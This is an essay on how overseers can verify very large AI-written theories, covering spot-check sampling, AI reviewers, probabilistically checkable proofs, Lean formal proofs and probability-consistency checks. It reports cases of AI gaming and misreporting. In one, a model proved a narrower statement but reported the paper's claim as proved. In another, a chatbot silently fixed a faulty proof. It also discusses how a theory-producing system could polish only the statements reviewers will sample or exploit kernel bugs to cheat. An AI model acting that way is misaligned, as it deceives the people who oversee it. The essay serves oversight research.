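An AI reviewer that read the whole theory and detected 70 per cent of its faults would find 700 of 1,000. People would then have to check its reports to separate the real faults from the false alarms. If 6.1 per cent of the reports were right, as on SPOT, they would have to check about 11,500. If 90 per cent were right, they would check fewer than 800. Either is far less work than reading a million statements, so having an AI read the whole theory and people check its reports looks like a stronger method than having people read a sample alone.

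The remaining 300 faults, however, are the ones the AI reviewer is worst at detecting. Adding more AI reviewers helps up to a point. In Litvak's test, all eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all eleven would miss any given error would have been less than one in 5,000, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a paper needed. A sample of statements could never contain an error of that kind.

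Other work also finds that AI reviewers make similar judgements. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes. If the AI reviewers resemble the model that wrote the theory, they may also share its mistakes. It is therefore still useful for people to check a random sample of the statements that the AI reviewers passed, and an overseer can apply the rule of three to the results.

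### Do AI critiques help people?

People could also read each fragment with an AI critique beside it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a similar task at Google DeepMind, in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI checker was right about 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, and individual people about 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, it was right about 60.5 per cent, and a majority vote of people about 71.3 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and also giving them the AI checker's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 per cent.

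When the assistant also showed its verdict and its confidence, people relied on it too much. Even the plain evidence stopped helping once they had practice, and the more leading forms of help became harmful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same weakness on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the model's two top answers made people much more accurate where the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. But in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, people with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the AI alone, and they copied fewer errors from it than it helped them avoid.

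There is less direct evidence about planted errors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, that gave AI feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, but its aim was to make reviews less vague. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a more relevant trial, in which 50 students would review a paper alone and then either see AI feedback or continue without it.

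On current evidence, spot-checks probably work best when reviewers see the sources that bear on a statement but not the AI's opinion of it. When two people read the same fragment, *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* gives a reason to show the AI's assessment to only one of them, since reviewers who have both read the assessment can repeat its mistakes and miss the same things.

### Theories that look better than they are

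Spot-checks would be even less reliable if machine-written theories tended to impress reviewers for the wrong reasons. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, compared theories by 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. Participants had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the estimated share of women among its authors, go with discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title and abstract, and which pairs of features matter in combination. They drew a causal diagram and wrote an explanation, then saw the results of a statistical analysis of the papers and could revise their theories.

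The AI theories were more elaborate. Before the results came out, a typical AI diagram had about seven causal paths and five unobserved variables, compared with five and two in a typical human diagram. The AI explanations were also more than twice as long. Raters who did not know who had written each theory preferred the AI ones. Theories with more causal paths received higher ratings, whether people or AIs had written them, but their predictions were no more accurate. An AI evaluator supplied the ratings for this comparison, but its scores agreed closely with those of two senior academics who rated a random subset (correlation 0.82).

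On two of the four prediction tasks, the AIs were more accurate than the average person, and on the other two there was no significant difference. The complexity did not measurably improve accuracy. This is a single study, and its benchmark was a set of correlations, so a theory could disagree with the benchmark and still be right about causes. But the result is a good reason to require reviewers of fragments to say whether a particular statement is true and what they checked it against, instead of giving a general score for quality.

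In the data, the combination of a social-science journal and more female authors had a negative effect on discussion of inequality. Everyone who chose that combination in the gender task, human or AI, predicted a positive effect. They would presumably have approved a theory that made the same mistake, so the detection rate d may be close to zero for errors that match what reviewers already believe.

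### Choosing a better sample

A simple random sample gives every statement the same chance of being drawn, although some matter much more than others. A reviewer can instead weight the draw by the number of conclusions that depend on each statement. Suppose 100,000 of the million statements each support 100 conclusions, and the other 900,000 each support one. A weighted sample of 3,000 would then take about 2,750 from the first group. If 100 statements in that group are faulty, the chance of drawing at least one rises from 26 per cent to about 94 per cent. But the other 900,000 statements now get only about 250 checks. Even if those checks find no faults, the upper bound on faults in that group rises from about 1,000 to about 11,000.

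The rule of three still applies to a clean weighted sample as a whole, but it now limits the share of links between statements and conclusions that start from a faulty statement. With 3,000 clean draws, that share is at most about 0.1 per cent. This is closer to what a user of the theory wants to know. The limit relies on a correct record of what depends on what, and this record would normally come from the system under review. The weighting also assumes that a statement is important if many conclusions depend on it. The safe dose of a drug for children with kidney failure might support only one conclusion, so it would have little chance of being drawn.

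Stratified sampling deals with that case by dividing the theory into subjects and sampling each separately. If 2,000 statements concern doses for children, a simple random sample of 3,000 would include about six of them, and six clean statements are compatible with a fault rate as high as 39 per cent. If the overseer instead reserves 300 of the 3,000 checks for this subject and finds no faults, the bound falls to 1 per cent, or about 20 faults. The other 2,700 checks, if also clean, still give a bound of about 1,100 faults for the rest of the theory, only slightly weaker than all 3,000 would give. The overseer can also send each subject to people who know it, which should raise d, and can measure d separately for each subject.

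However, someone has to know in advance which subjects are dangerous, and a statement filed under the wrong subject won't get the extra attention. Also, if twenty subjects each have their own 95 per cent bound, the chance that all twenty bounds hold could be as low as 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them at once, the overseer has to use a bound of about 6/n for each subject instead of 3/n.

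If the developers, or the system itself, can tell which statements reviewers will read, they could polish only those, and neither method would show much about the rest. The sample should therefore be drawn only after the theory is fixed. The developers could publish a hash of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and a public source of random numbers could then pick the statements. With Scientist AI, they would have to fix the networks and the list of questions in the same way. These steps do not improve the bound, but without them it may not hold. They require that nobody can predict or influence the draw, but not that anyone knows where the risk lies.

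The overseer must also count every sample, including those in which reviewers found faults. Suppose a theory has 1,000 faults, and after each failed check the developers correct only the faults that reviewers found and ask for a new sample of 3,000 statements. Even if reviewers miss nothing, about 5 per cent of such samples will contain no faults. In twenty attempts, the developers therefore have roughly a two in three chance of getting at least one clean sample, even though more than 900 faults remain in the theory. A clean sample is evidence only about the version that reviewers read, so any statements that change when new data arrive need a sample of their own.

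## When can a proof be trusted without being read?

Random sampling is bad at finding rare faults, but there are two ways to write a proof so that people can trust it without reading it. An author can rewrite the proof so that any fatal error affects a large part of the text and a few random checks will expose it. Or the author can write the proof in a language so exact that a small program can check every step. Both methods depend on features that most theories about the world lack.

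### The Hadamard code

An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string from which a reader can recover the message even if parts of the string are damaged. Such a code can spread a small difference between two messages over the whole string. The Hadamard code, which NASA used in 1971 to send photographs back from Mars, is a simple example.

Take a message m of 20 bits. The code has one position for every possible selection of those bits, including the empty selection, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 positions. The entry at each position is 0 if the selected bits contain an even number of ones and 1 if they contain an odd number. If a is a string of 20 bits whose ones mark the selection, the entry at position a is

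H(a) = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₂₀m₂₀ (mod 2)

A three-bit message has an encoding with eight positions. The message 100 becomes 00001111 and 101 becomes 01011010. These messages differ in one of three bits, but their encodings differ in four of eight positions.

The encodings of any two different messages disagree at exactly half of their positions. If the messages differ in bit 7, for example, we can pair each selection that leaves out bit 7 with the same selection plus bit 7. Adding the bit changes the entry only for the message in which bit 7 is a one, so the encodings disagree at exactly one position in each pair.

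A reader who checks one random position therefore has a 1/2 chance of telling the two messages apart. The chance that twenty independent checks all miss the difference is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. But the encoding turns 20 bits into more than a million, and a 1,000-bit message would need more positions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### The linearity test

This calculation assumes that both strings are genuine encodings. An author whom the reader does not trust could supply a table of 1,048,576 entries that encodes no message at all. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a quick test for this in 1993. The reader picks two positions a and b at random, adds them bit by bit to get a third position, a + b, and checks whether the entries f satisfy

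f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b) (mod 2)

A genuine encoding always passes the test. A table that differs from every genuine encoding in at least a fraction ε of its positions fails each round with probability at least ε. If that fraction is at least 10 per cent, the table has less than a 1 in 37,000 chance of passing 100 rounds, which require reading at most 300 entries. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) states the general lesson that a table far from having this property always violates it in many small, local checks.

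The test catches widespread errors, but a table with a single wrong entry will nearly always pass, since three lookups have only about three chances in a million of hitting it. The reader can still learn the correct entry at any position a without finding the error, by picking a random b, looking up f(b) and f(a + b), and adding them. If 1 per cent of the table is wrong, this gives the right value at least 98 per cent of the time, even if the entry at a is wrong.

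### The PCP theorem

To make a proof checkable this way, the author first translates "this proof is valid" into a list of equations about bits, which all hold only if the proof contains no error. If there are a million equations and the proof violates one, a reader who checks a single equation at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the violation. If the reader instead adds up a random selection of the equations, the sum is wrong half the time, because half of all selections include the violated equation. When the equations are linear, the sum involves only the parity of some selection of the proof's bits. That parity is a single entry in the proof's Hadamard table, so the reader can check the whole sum by looking up one entry.

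Real proofs also need equations that multiply bits. The table must then include entries for products, and the reader must check that these are consistent with the entries for single bits. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2026) uses an extended Hadamard code of this kind, with one test for addition and another for multiplication.

The Hadamard code alone would make the rewritten proof impossibly long. The PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, solves this problem by using more compact codes for most of the work. (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof".) According to *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026), the linearity test still has a role in the full proof, where it reduces the number of bits that the reader has to look at. The theorem is usually written as

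NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]

An author can rewrite any formal proof of length n as a new proof whose length is at most a fixed power of n. The reader tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a fixed number of bits, whether the proof is one page or a million pages long. If the author has correctly rewritten a valid proof, the reader always accepts. If the claim is false, the reader rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever text the author supplies. Repeating the check 20 times reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million.

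The reader still has to read the claim in full. The guarantee covers only the claim, not every line of the argument, so if the claim is true, the argument may pass with a few scattered errors.

### Why this does not work for an ordinary theory

The PCP theorem applies only to claims in a formal language with exact rules that settle whether each step is valid. "Standing water increases the number of mosquitoes" is not in a formal language, and no rule determines whether it is correct, so an author has no equations to write down.

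Encoding the text of a theory would help an overseer check whether two copies match, but not whether the theory is true. Changing one word would alter about half of the positions in a Hadamard encoding, so the overseer could confirm a match by comparing a few positions. If both copies contained the same false statement about an enzyme, their encodings would still match.

If the theory were formal, a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) could certify that its predictions follow from its premises, but not that the premises are true. The proofs in guaranteed-safe AI have the same limitation.

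### Interactive proofs for machine learning

Some computer scientists have designed protocols in which data take the place of axioms. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), by Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum and colleagues, considers a prover that has learned a rule from data and claims that the rule is about as accurate as any in a given class. The verifier has its own smaller or cheaper set of data.

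Testing a rule on 10,000 fresh cases gives its error rate to within about one percentage point, however complicated the rule is. It is harder to tell whether a better rule exists. An error rate of 15 per cent might be the best anyone could do with noisy data, or the prover might have done a poor job.

Sometimes the prover can supply evidence that no better rule exists. Suppose every rule in the class predicts a toxic reaction when the dose is above some threshold, and the prover claims that every threshold is wrong for at least 10 per cent of patients. The prover points out that 10 per cent of patients took less than 20 mg and had a reaction, while another 10 per cent took more than 40 mg and did not. A threshold of 20 mg or more is wrong about everyone in the first group, and any lower threshold is wrong about everyone in the second. The verifier only needs to check the two percentages on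 its own data, without searching through thresholds.

Goldwasser and colleagues applied this idea to a class of rules that combine many thresholds. If d measures how varied the class is, learning a good rule takes a number of examples proportional to d, but verifying one takes only about √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. When d is one million, verification needs roughly a thousandth as many examples. They also found a class for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning. Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer later proved, in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2023), that the number of examples needed for verification must grow at least as fast as √d. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Tom Gur and colleagues designed a protocol for rules that depend on only k of a large number of inputs. The amount of data the verifier needs does not grow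 with the total number of inputs.

These protocols are closer to what an overseer of an empirical theory needs, because the verifier tests the prover's claim against data the prover did not choose. But the guarantee covers only prediction errors on cases from the same source as the data. Two theories can predict the same patient records equally well but differ on which of two things causes the other, which would lead to different treatments. The protocols also need a mathematically defined class of rules, and a theory in ordinary language does not belong to one.

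### The philosophers' dispute

A PCP leaves a small chance of accepting a false claim, and philosophers disagree about whether such evidence can replace a proof. Their usual example is Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number at random and do a calculation with it. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will reveal this, so the chance that twenty random choices all fail to reveal it is less than one in a trillion. Even so, mathematicians do not count passing all twenty tests as a proof that n is prime.

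*The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (Fallis, 1997) argues that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs. They accept long proofs that very few people have checked, and the chance of an unnoticed mistake in such a proof is often far higher than one in a trillion, an error rate that a probabilistic proof can achieve.

Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that probabilistic proofs differ from ordinary ones in a way that matters. An ordinary proof is transferable, meaning that an expert can be convinced by the proof alone, without trusting its author. Suppose someone runs a primality test and publishes twenty numbers, none of which showed the tested number to be composite. An expert has to trust that the tester picked the twenty at random, because the tester might have tried thousands and published only those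 that suited the claim. The expert can repeat the test with fresh random numbers, but is then convinced by the new test rather than the published one. Jeffrey Jackson disputed Easwaran's definition of transferability in *Randomized Arguments Are Transferable* (2009).

For an overseer, Fallis is right about the size of the risk, since a safety case contains many uncertainties larger than one in a million. Easwaran's point matters more in practice, because the people who rely on a safety case usually did not do the checks themselves. A regulator who reads that a random sample was clean has to trust whoever drew the sample, unless the draw was public or the regulator can repeat it. This problem goes away if a program checks every step of a proof, because anyone can rerun the program and get the same result.

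### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of several hundred pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

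Hales had already begun work on a proof that would not depend on referees. A formal proof spells out every step from the axioms in a language with fixed rules, and a program called a proof assistant checks the steps. Hales and 21 colleagues finished the work in 2014 and described it in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and one group of calculations took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

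Most mathematicians who write formal proofs today use Lean, which relies on a small trusted kernel to check proofs from untrusted sources (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). For example, the kernel accepts a statement B if the proof has already established A and "if A then B". The check is the same whether a mathematician, an AI or an adversary wrote the proof. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is much smaller than most of the proofs it checks.

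### Machine-made proofs in 2026

Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that teams of volunteers spent years on a single theorem. AI systems now write most of the proof code. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir", and that one mathematician held back a result because its Lean check had not finished.

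These proofs are too long to read. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof of Fermat's theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another recent project has more than 50 million. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, has 2.5 million. A person reading 100 lines a day would need about 68 years to read Mathlib, but one of Lean's newer kernels checks it in about 100 seconds.

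On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised 14 others. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that relied on the wrong sign, an error that a human referee can easily miss.

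Later that month, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It states that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, and the Lean check showed that the result was correct. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days. These made it easier for people to see why the result was correct.

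Formal proofs can also cover software. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its Claude models had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Earlier work was very slow, and verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. The new proofs are narrower than the word "verified" suggests. For a library for RISC-V chips, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It does not cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs.

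### What people still have to read

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they care about. The Xena post gives two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof, which the kernel would accept.

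The statement's meaning also depends on its definitions. If a theory defined a "safe dose" as any dose below 500 mg, a proof that 400 mg is a safe dose would be short and valid, but it would not show that 400 mg is harmless. Definitions in advanced mathematics are often long. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, a small fraction of the 250,000 lines that the file containing the statement imports. Even so, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

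Reading the statement may also reveal that the code proves something other than what the paper claims. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar check of one website's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved.

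The axioms a proof uses need reading too. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The proof used an optional axiom that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code. For one unusual input, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers, creating a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The kernel worked correctly, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

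Occasionally the kernel itself is wrong. In July 2026, someone used AI to help exploit a bug in Lean's kernel and produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and de Moura reports that Claude wrote one of them together with a proof that it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent.

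Running several kernels protects well against accidental bugs, but less well against an author who looks for bugs on purpose. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a single proof could exploit both the July bug and an unrelated bug in a second kernel. An overseer who suspects that a theory-outputting AI might cheat should treat agreement between kernels as strong evidence, but not count the kernels as independent checks.

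### A statement that did not say what people meant

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The official problem statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, has an option that allows an external force, although most experts understood the question to be about a fluid without one.

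In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up under a force designed for the purpose, and published a version of the proof in Lean. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians then proved that this method cannot work without such a force. OpenAI's proof settles the prize problem as Fefferman wrote it, but not the question that most specialists had in mind. One of them, Luis Silvestre, told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved".

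The fault was in the wording of the problem before anyone translated it into Lean, so no kernel could have caught it. The statement is short, and experts had 26 years to find the fault. A description of harm for an AI's guardrail would probably get less scrutiny, and a system that searches for any way to satisfy the description may find one that its writers never considered.

The same proof shows why people should not treat a readable paper and its formal version as interchangeable. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that some steps differ. For example, to bound m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs m + 5. They claim that the Lean check does not show that the written argument is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

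They also gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound. An overseer faces the same risk if an AI supplies a theory in both plain English and a formal version, because the machine check applies only to the formal version.

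### What an empirical theory would gain

*KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool closer to what an overseer would need. It uses AI agents to translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean, one result at a time, following the paper's own argument. If a step relies on something the paper cites or assumes without proof, the tool turns that into a named hypothesis and marks the result as conditionally verified. Wang tested the tool on early versions of three published papers that later needed corrections. In all three, it found the known error at the step named in the correction. When the same language model worked with Lean directly, without the tool, it sometimes proved a narrower statement than the paper's but reported the paper's statement as proved.

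An overseer could treat the empirical statements in a theory as named hypotheses in the same way. Each checked prediction would then come with a list of the statements its derivation uses. Suppose a prediction about a drug relies on 15 statements out of a million. Experts could read those 15 and the definitions behind them, which would tell them far more about the prediction than a random sample of 3,000. The lists would also supply the record of dependencies that weighted sampling needs, so the overseer would not have to rely on the system's own report of them.

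Formal derivations would also reveal some omissions, such as the missing thirteenth pathway in the theory of drug clearance. Deriving the level of a drug in the blood from twelve pathways requires assuming that there are no others, and a formal derivation would have to include that assumption among its hypotheses. A reviewer could then question the assumption, but could only say it was false if they knew about the thirteenth pathway or thought to look for it.

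The hypotheses themselves remain as uncertain as before. If a conclusion follows from hypotheses H₁ to H_k, then

P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(H₁ is false) + … + P(H_k is false)

If a valid proof derives a conclusion from 15 hypotheses that are each 99 per cent likely to be true, the conclusion has at most a 15 per cent chance of being false. With 100 such hypotheses, that upper limit reaches 100 per cent, so the proof guarantees nothing about how likely the conclusion is. Even a flawless proof can therefore give little assurance if it relies on many statements about the world, and the only remedy is better evidence for those statements.

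Most of what Scientist AI produces would not have a derivation of this kind. In the example of the patient whose kidneys may clear a drug slowly, a kernel could check the arithmetic behind the answer of 0.22. But the three probabilities used in that arithmetic come from a neural network, without steps that a kernel could check.

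## What do a theory's answers to questions reveal?

Where no formal derivation exists, an overseer can still question the system and judge its answers. This works for a theory of any size because nobody has to read it. The overseer can compare predictions with observations not used in training, check the answers against each other, or ask directly whether something would cause harm. Each method can expose errors, but none can show that the theory is true.

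### Predictions and outcomes

Suppose a system forecasts a 10 per cent chance of a toxic reaction to a drug for each of 1,000 patients. If the forecasts are right and the patients react independently, the number of reactions will nearly always be between 70 and 130. A count of 160 would refute the forecasts, but a count of 100 would be weaker evidence for them, because a system given only the average rate would have made the same forecasts.

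The Brier score helps distinguish informed forecasts from those that give everyone the average risk. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 for a reaction, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. A system that gave every patient a 10 per cent risk would score about 0.09. One that correctly identified 200 patients with a 50 per cent risk, and gave the other 800 a risk of zero, would score about 0.05.

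The system must not have seen the outcomes before. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models to forecast stock returns, and chose dates after the release of the model they studied most closely. They warn that some of the other models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would make those models look more accurate than they are.

Good predictions can also come from a false theory. For centuries, many doctors blamed malaria on bad air from swamps. Their theory correctly predicts that people who live near swamps fall ill more often, and that draining a swamp reduces the disease. Questions about swamps would not have exposed the mistake, but asking whether fine nets over beds prevent malaria would have, because a net lets air through and keeps mosquitoes out. The most informative questions are therefore those on which rival theories disagree.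 To ask them, someone first has to think of a rival theory or get the system to supply one. Someone then has to test the answers by observation, and some tests should never be run, such as releasing a new pathogen to see whether it spreads.

### Checking answers against each other

Consistency checks do not require anyone to know the right answer. Let A be "this patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly" and B be "the drug level will pass the safe limit". If the system gives P(A) = 0.8 and P(B given A) = 0.5, then the rules of probability require

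P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If the system answers 0.25 when asked for P(A and B), at least one of the three numbers must be wrong, but the check does not show which.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed in 2023 using such checks to evaluate AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows. Paleka and other colleagues later applied the idea to forecasts by language models, measuring inconsistency by how much someone could profit by betting against them. Andrews and Sarkar extended this to whole sets of related forecasts. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. At the model's odds, a gambler could buy a bet that pays one dollar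 on each of the two ranges for about 78 cents in total, sell the same bet on the combined range for about 82 cents, and keep the difference whatever the stock did.

The guaranteed profit per dollar staked also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. If the answers are adjusted to make the whole set consistent, while keeping the largest change to any one answer as small as possible, that largest change equals the guaranteed profit. Across the 15 models, the average ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, although Brier scores varied much less across the models, from 0.197 to 0.216.

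Consistency depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. They usually put each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock at once, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. An overseer should therefore ask related questions separately, because a system that sees them together can adjust its answers to match. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or a mention that a phone battery was at 70 per cent, made the forecasts much less consistent.

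Potash tested whether seven models applied the rules of probability to facts they had to infer. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a table shows how often each source has been right before. The model has to judge whether one newspaper is careful or careless. The correct values are a 0.258 chance that it is careful, a 0.114 chance of closure if it is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. Together these give

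0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

which should match the answer to a direct question about closure. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure that its other answers implied. Where the two were far apart (by more than about 12 percentage points when the probability was near one half), the direct answer's average error was between two and five times as large as where they nearly matched. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. An overseer can still use the gap to decide which answers need expert attention.

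It is less clear which of the two figures to believe. The figure built from separate answers was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This matters for Scientist AI because its slower route builds an answer in the same way. That route might still work, since the models in the test were not trained to build answers this way, but the result shows that breaking a question into parts is not enough to make the answer more accurate.

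Asking a question again in different words helps distinguish unstable answers from stable but inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap persisted across three wordings, and averaging would not remove that part.

### Consistent and false

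A set of answers can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Suppose a system has learned the old theory of malaria and gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does bad air from swamps cause malaria? | 0.99 |
| If it does, would a net that lets air through fail to protect a sleeper? | 0.90 |
| Are both of these true? | 0.891 |
| Is malaria caused by something else? | 0.01 |

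The answers are consistent with one another, since the product of the first two is 0.891 and the first and last add up to 1. But they are wrong, because swamp air does not cause malaria and nets do protect people. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. That forecaster's answers are perfectly consistent, whatever questions anyone asks.

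If the answers fail a consistency check, they don't all come from a single set of probabilities. Passing a check is weaker evidence that they do when developers have trained the system to pass it. Scientist AI's training penalises inconsistent answers, so an overseer should expect the system to do well on the relations covered in training. Checks on other relations, or on translations and unusual wordings, would be more informative.

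### The gap between theory and answer

When someone queries a theory, a neural network estimates what the theory implies, so a wrong answer may come from a fault in either the theory or the network.

One of Potash's tests shows how a network can have every relevant fact right and still give the wrong answer. The models received a table of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians had charged some slowly and others fast, and had used slow charging more often on the older line. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The correct method is to find the success rate for slow charging on each line and weight it by that line's share of all the batteries:

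0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

When Potash asked for these four numbers separately, DeepSeek V4-Pro got them all right. But when asked the question directly, it answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. That figure is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. Nearly all the other answers about causes in the test were consistent. Someone who saw only the 0.6735 might have concluded that the model had the four numbers wrong, when its mistake was in combining them.

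A network can also give good forecasts even if the theory is wrong about what causes toxic reactions. It might have learned from past cases that patients from a certain hospital often have them. Its forecasts for that hospital would fail when the hospital changed its patients or its drugs.

An overseer can test the network separately on fragments small enough for exact calculation. A fragment with ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 combinations, so an ordinary program can add up their probabilities and compare the result with the network's answer. If the two differ, the network's answer is wrong, whether or not the fragment is true. Forty variables have about a trillion combinations, and as more are added, exact calculation soon becomes impossible in general. The test therefore works best on the simplest questions, where the network is probably most reliable anyway.

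Scientist AI's 2026 design makes the separation harder, because much of the theory stays in the network's weights until somebody asks for it. An answer should then be judged against the posterior, which nobody can compute.

### Asking about harm

The overseer can also ask the theory how likely releasing a document or carrying out a plan is to cause harm. A high probability is useful even if it is wrong, because it gives people a reason to stop and investigate. A low probability is more dangerous to rely on, and people usually cannot test it by waiting to see what happens.

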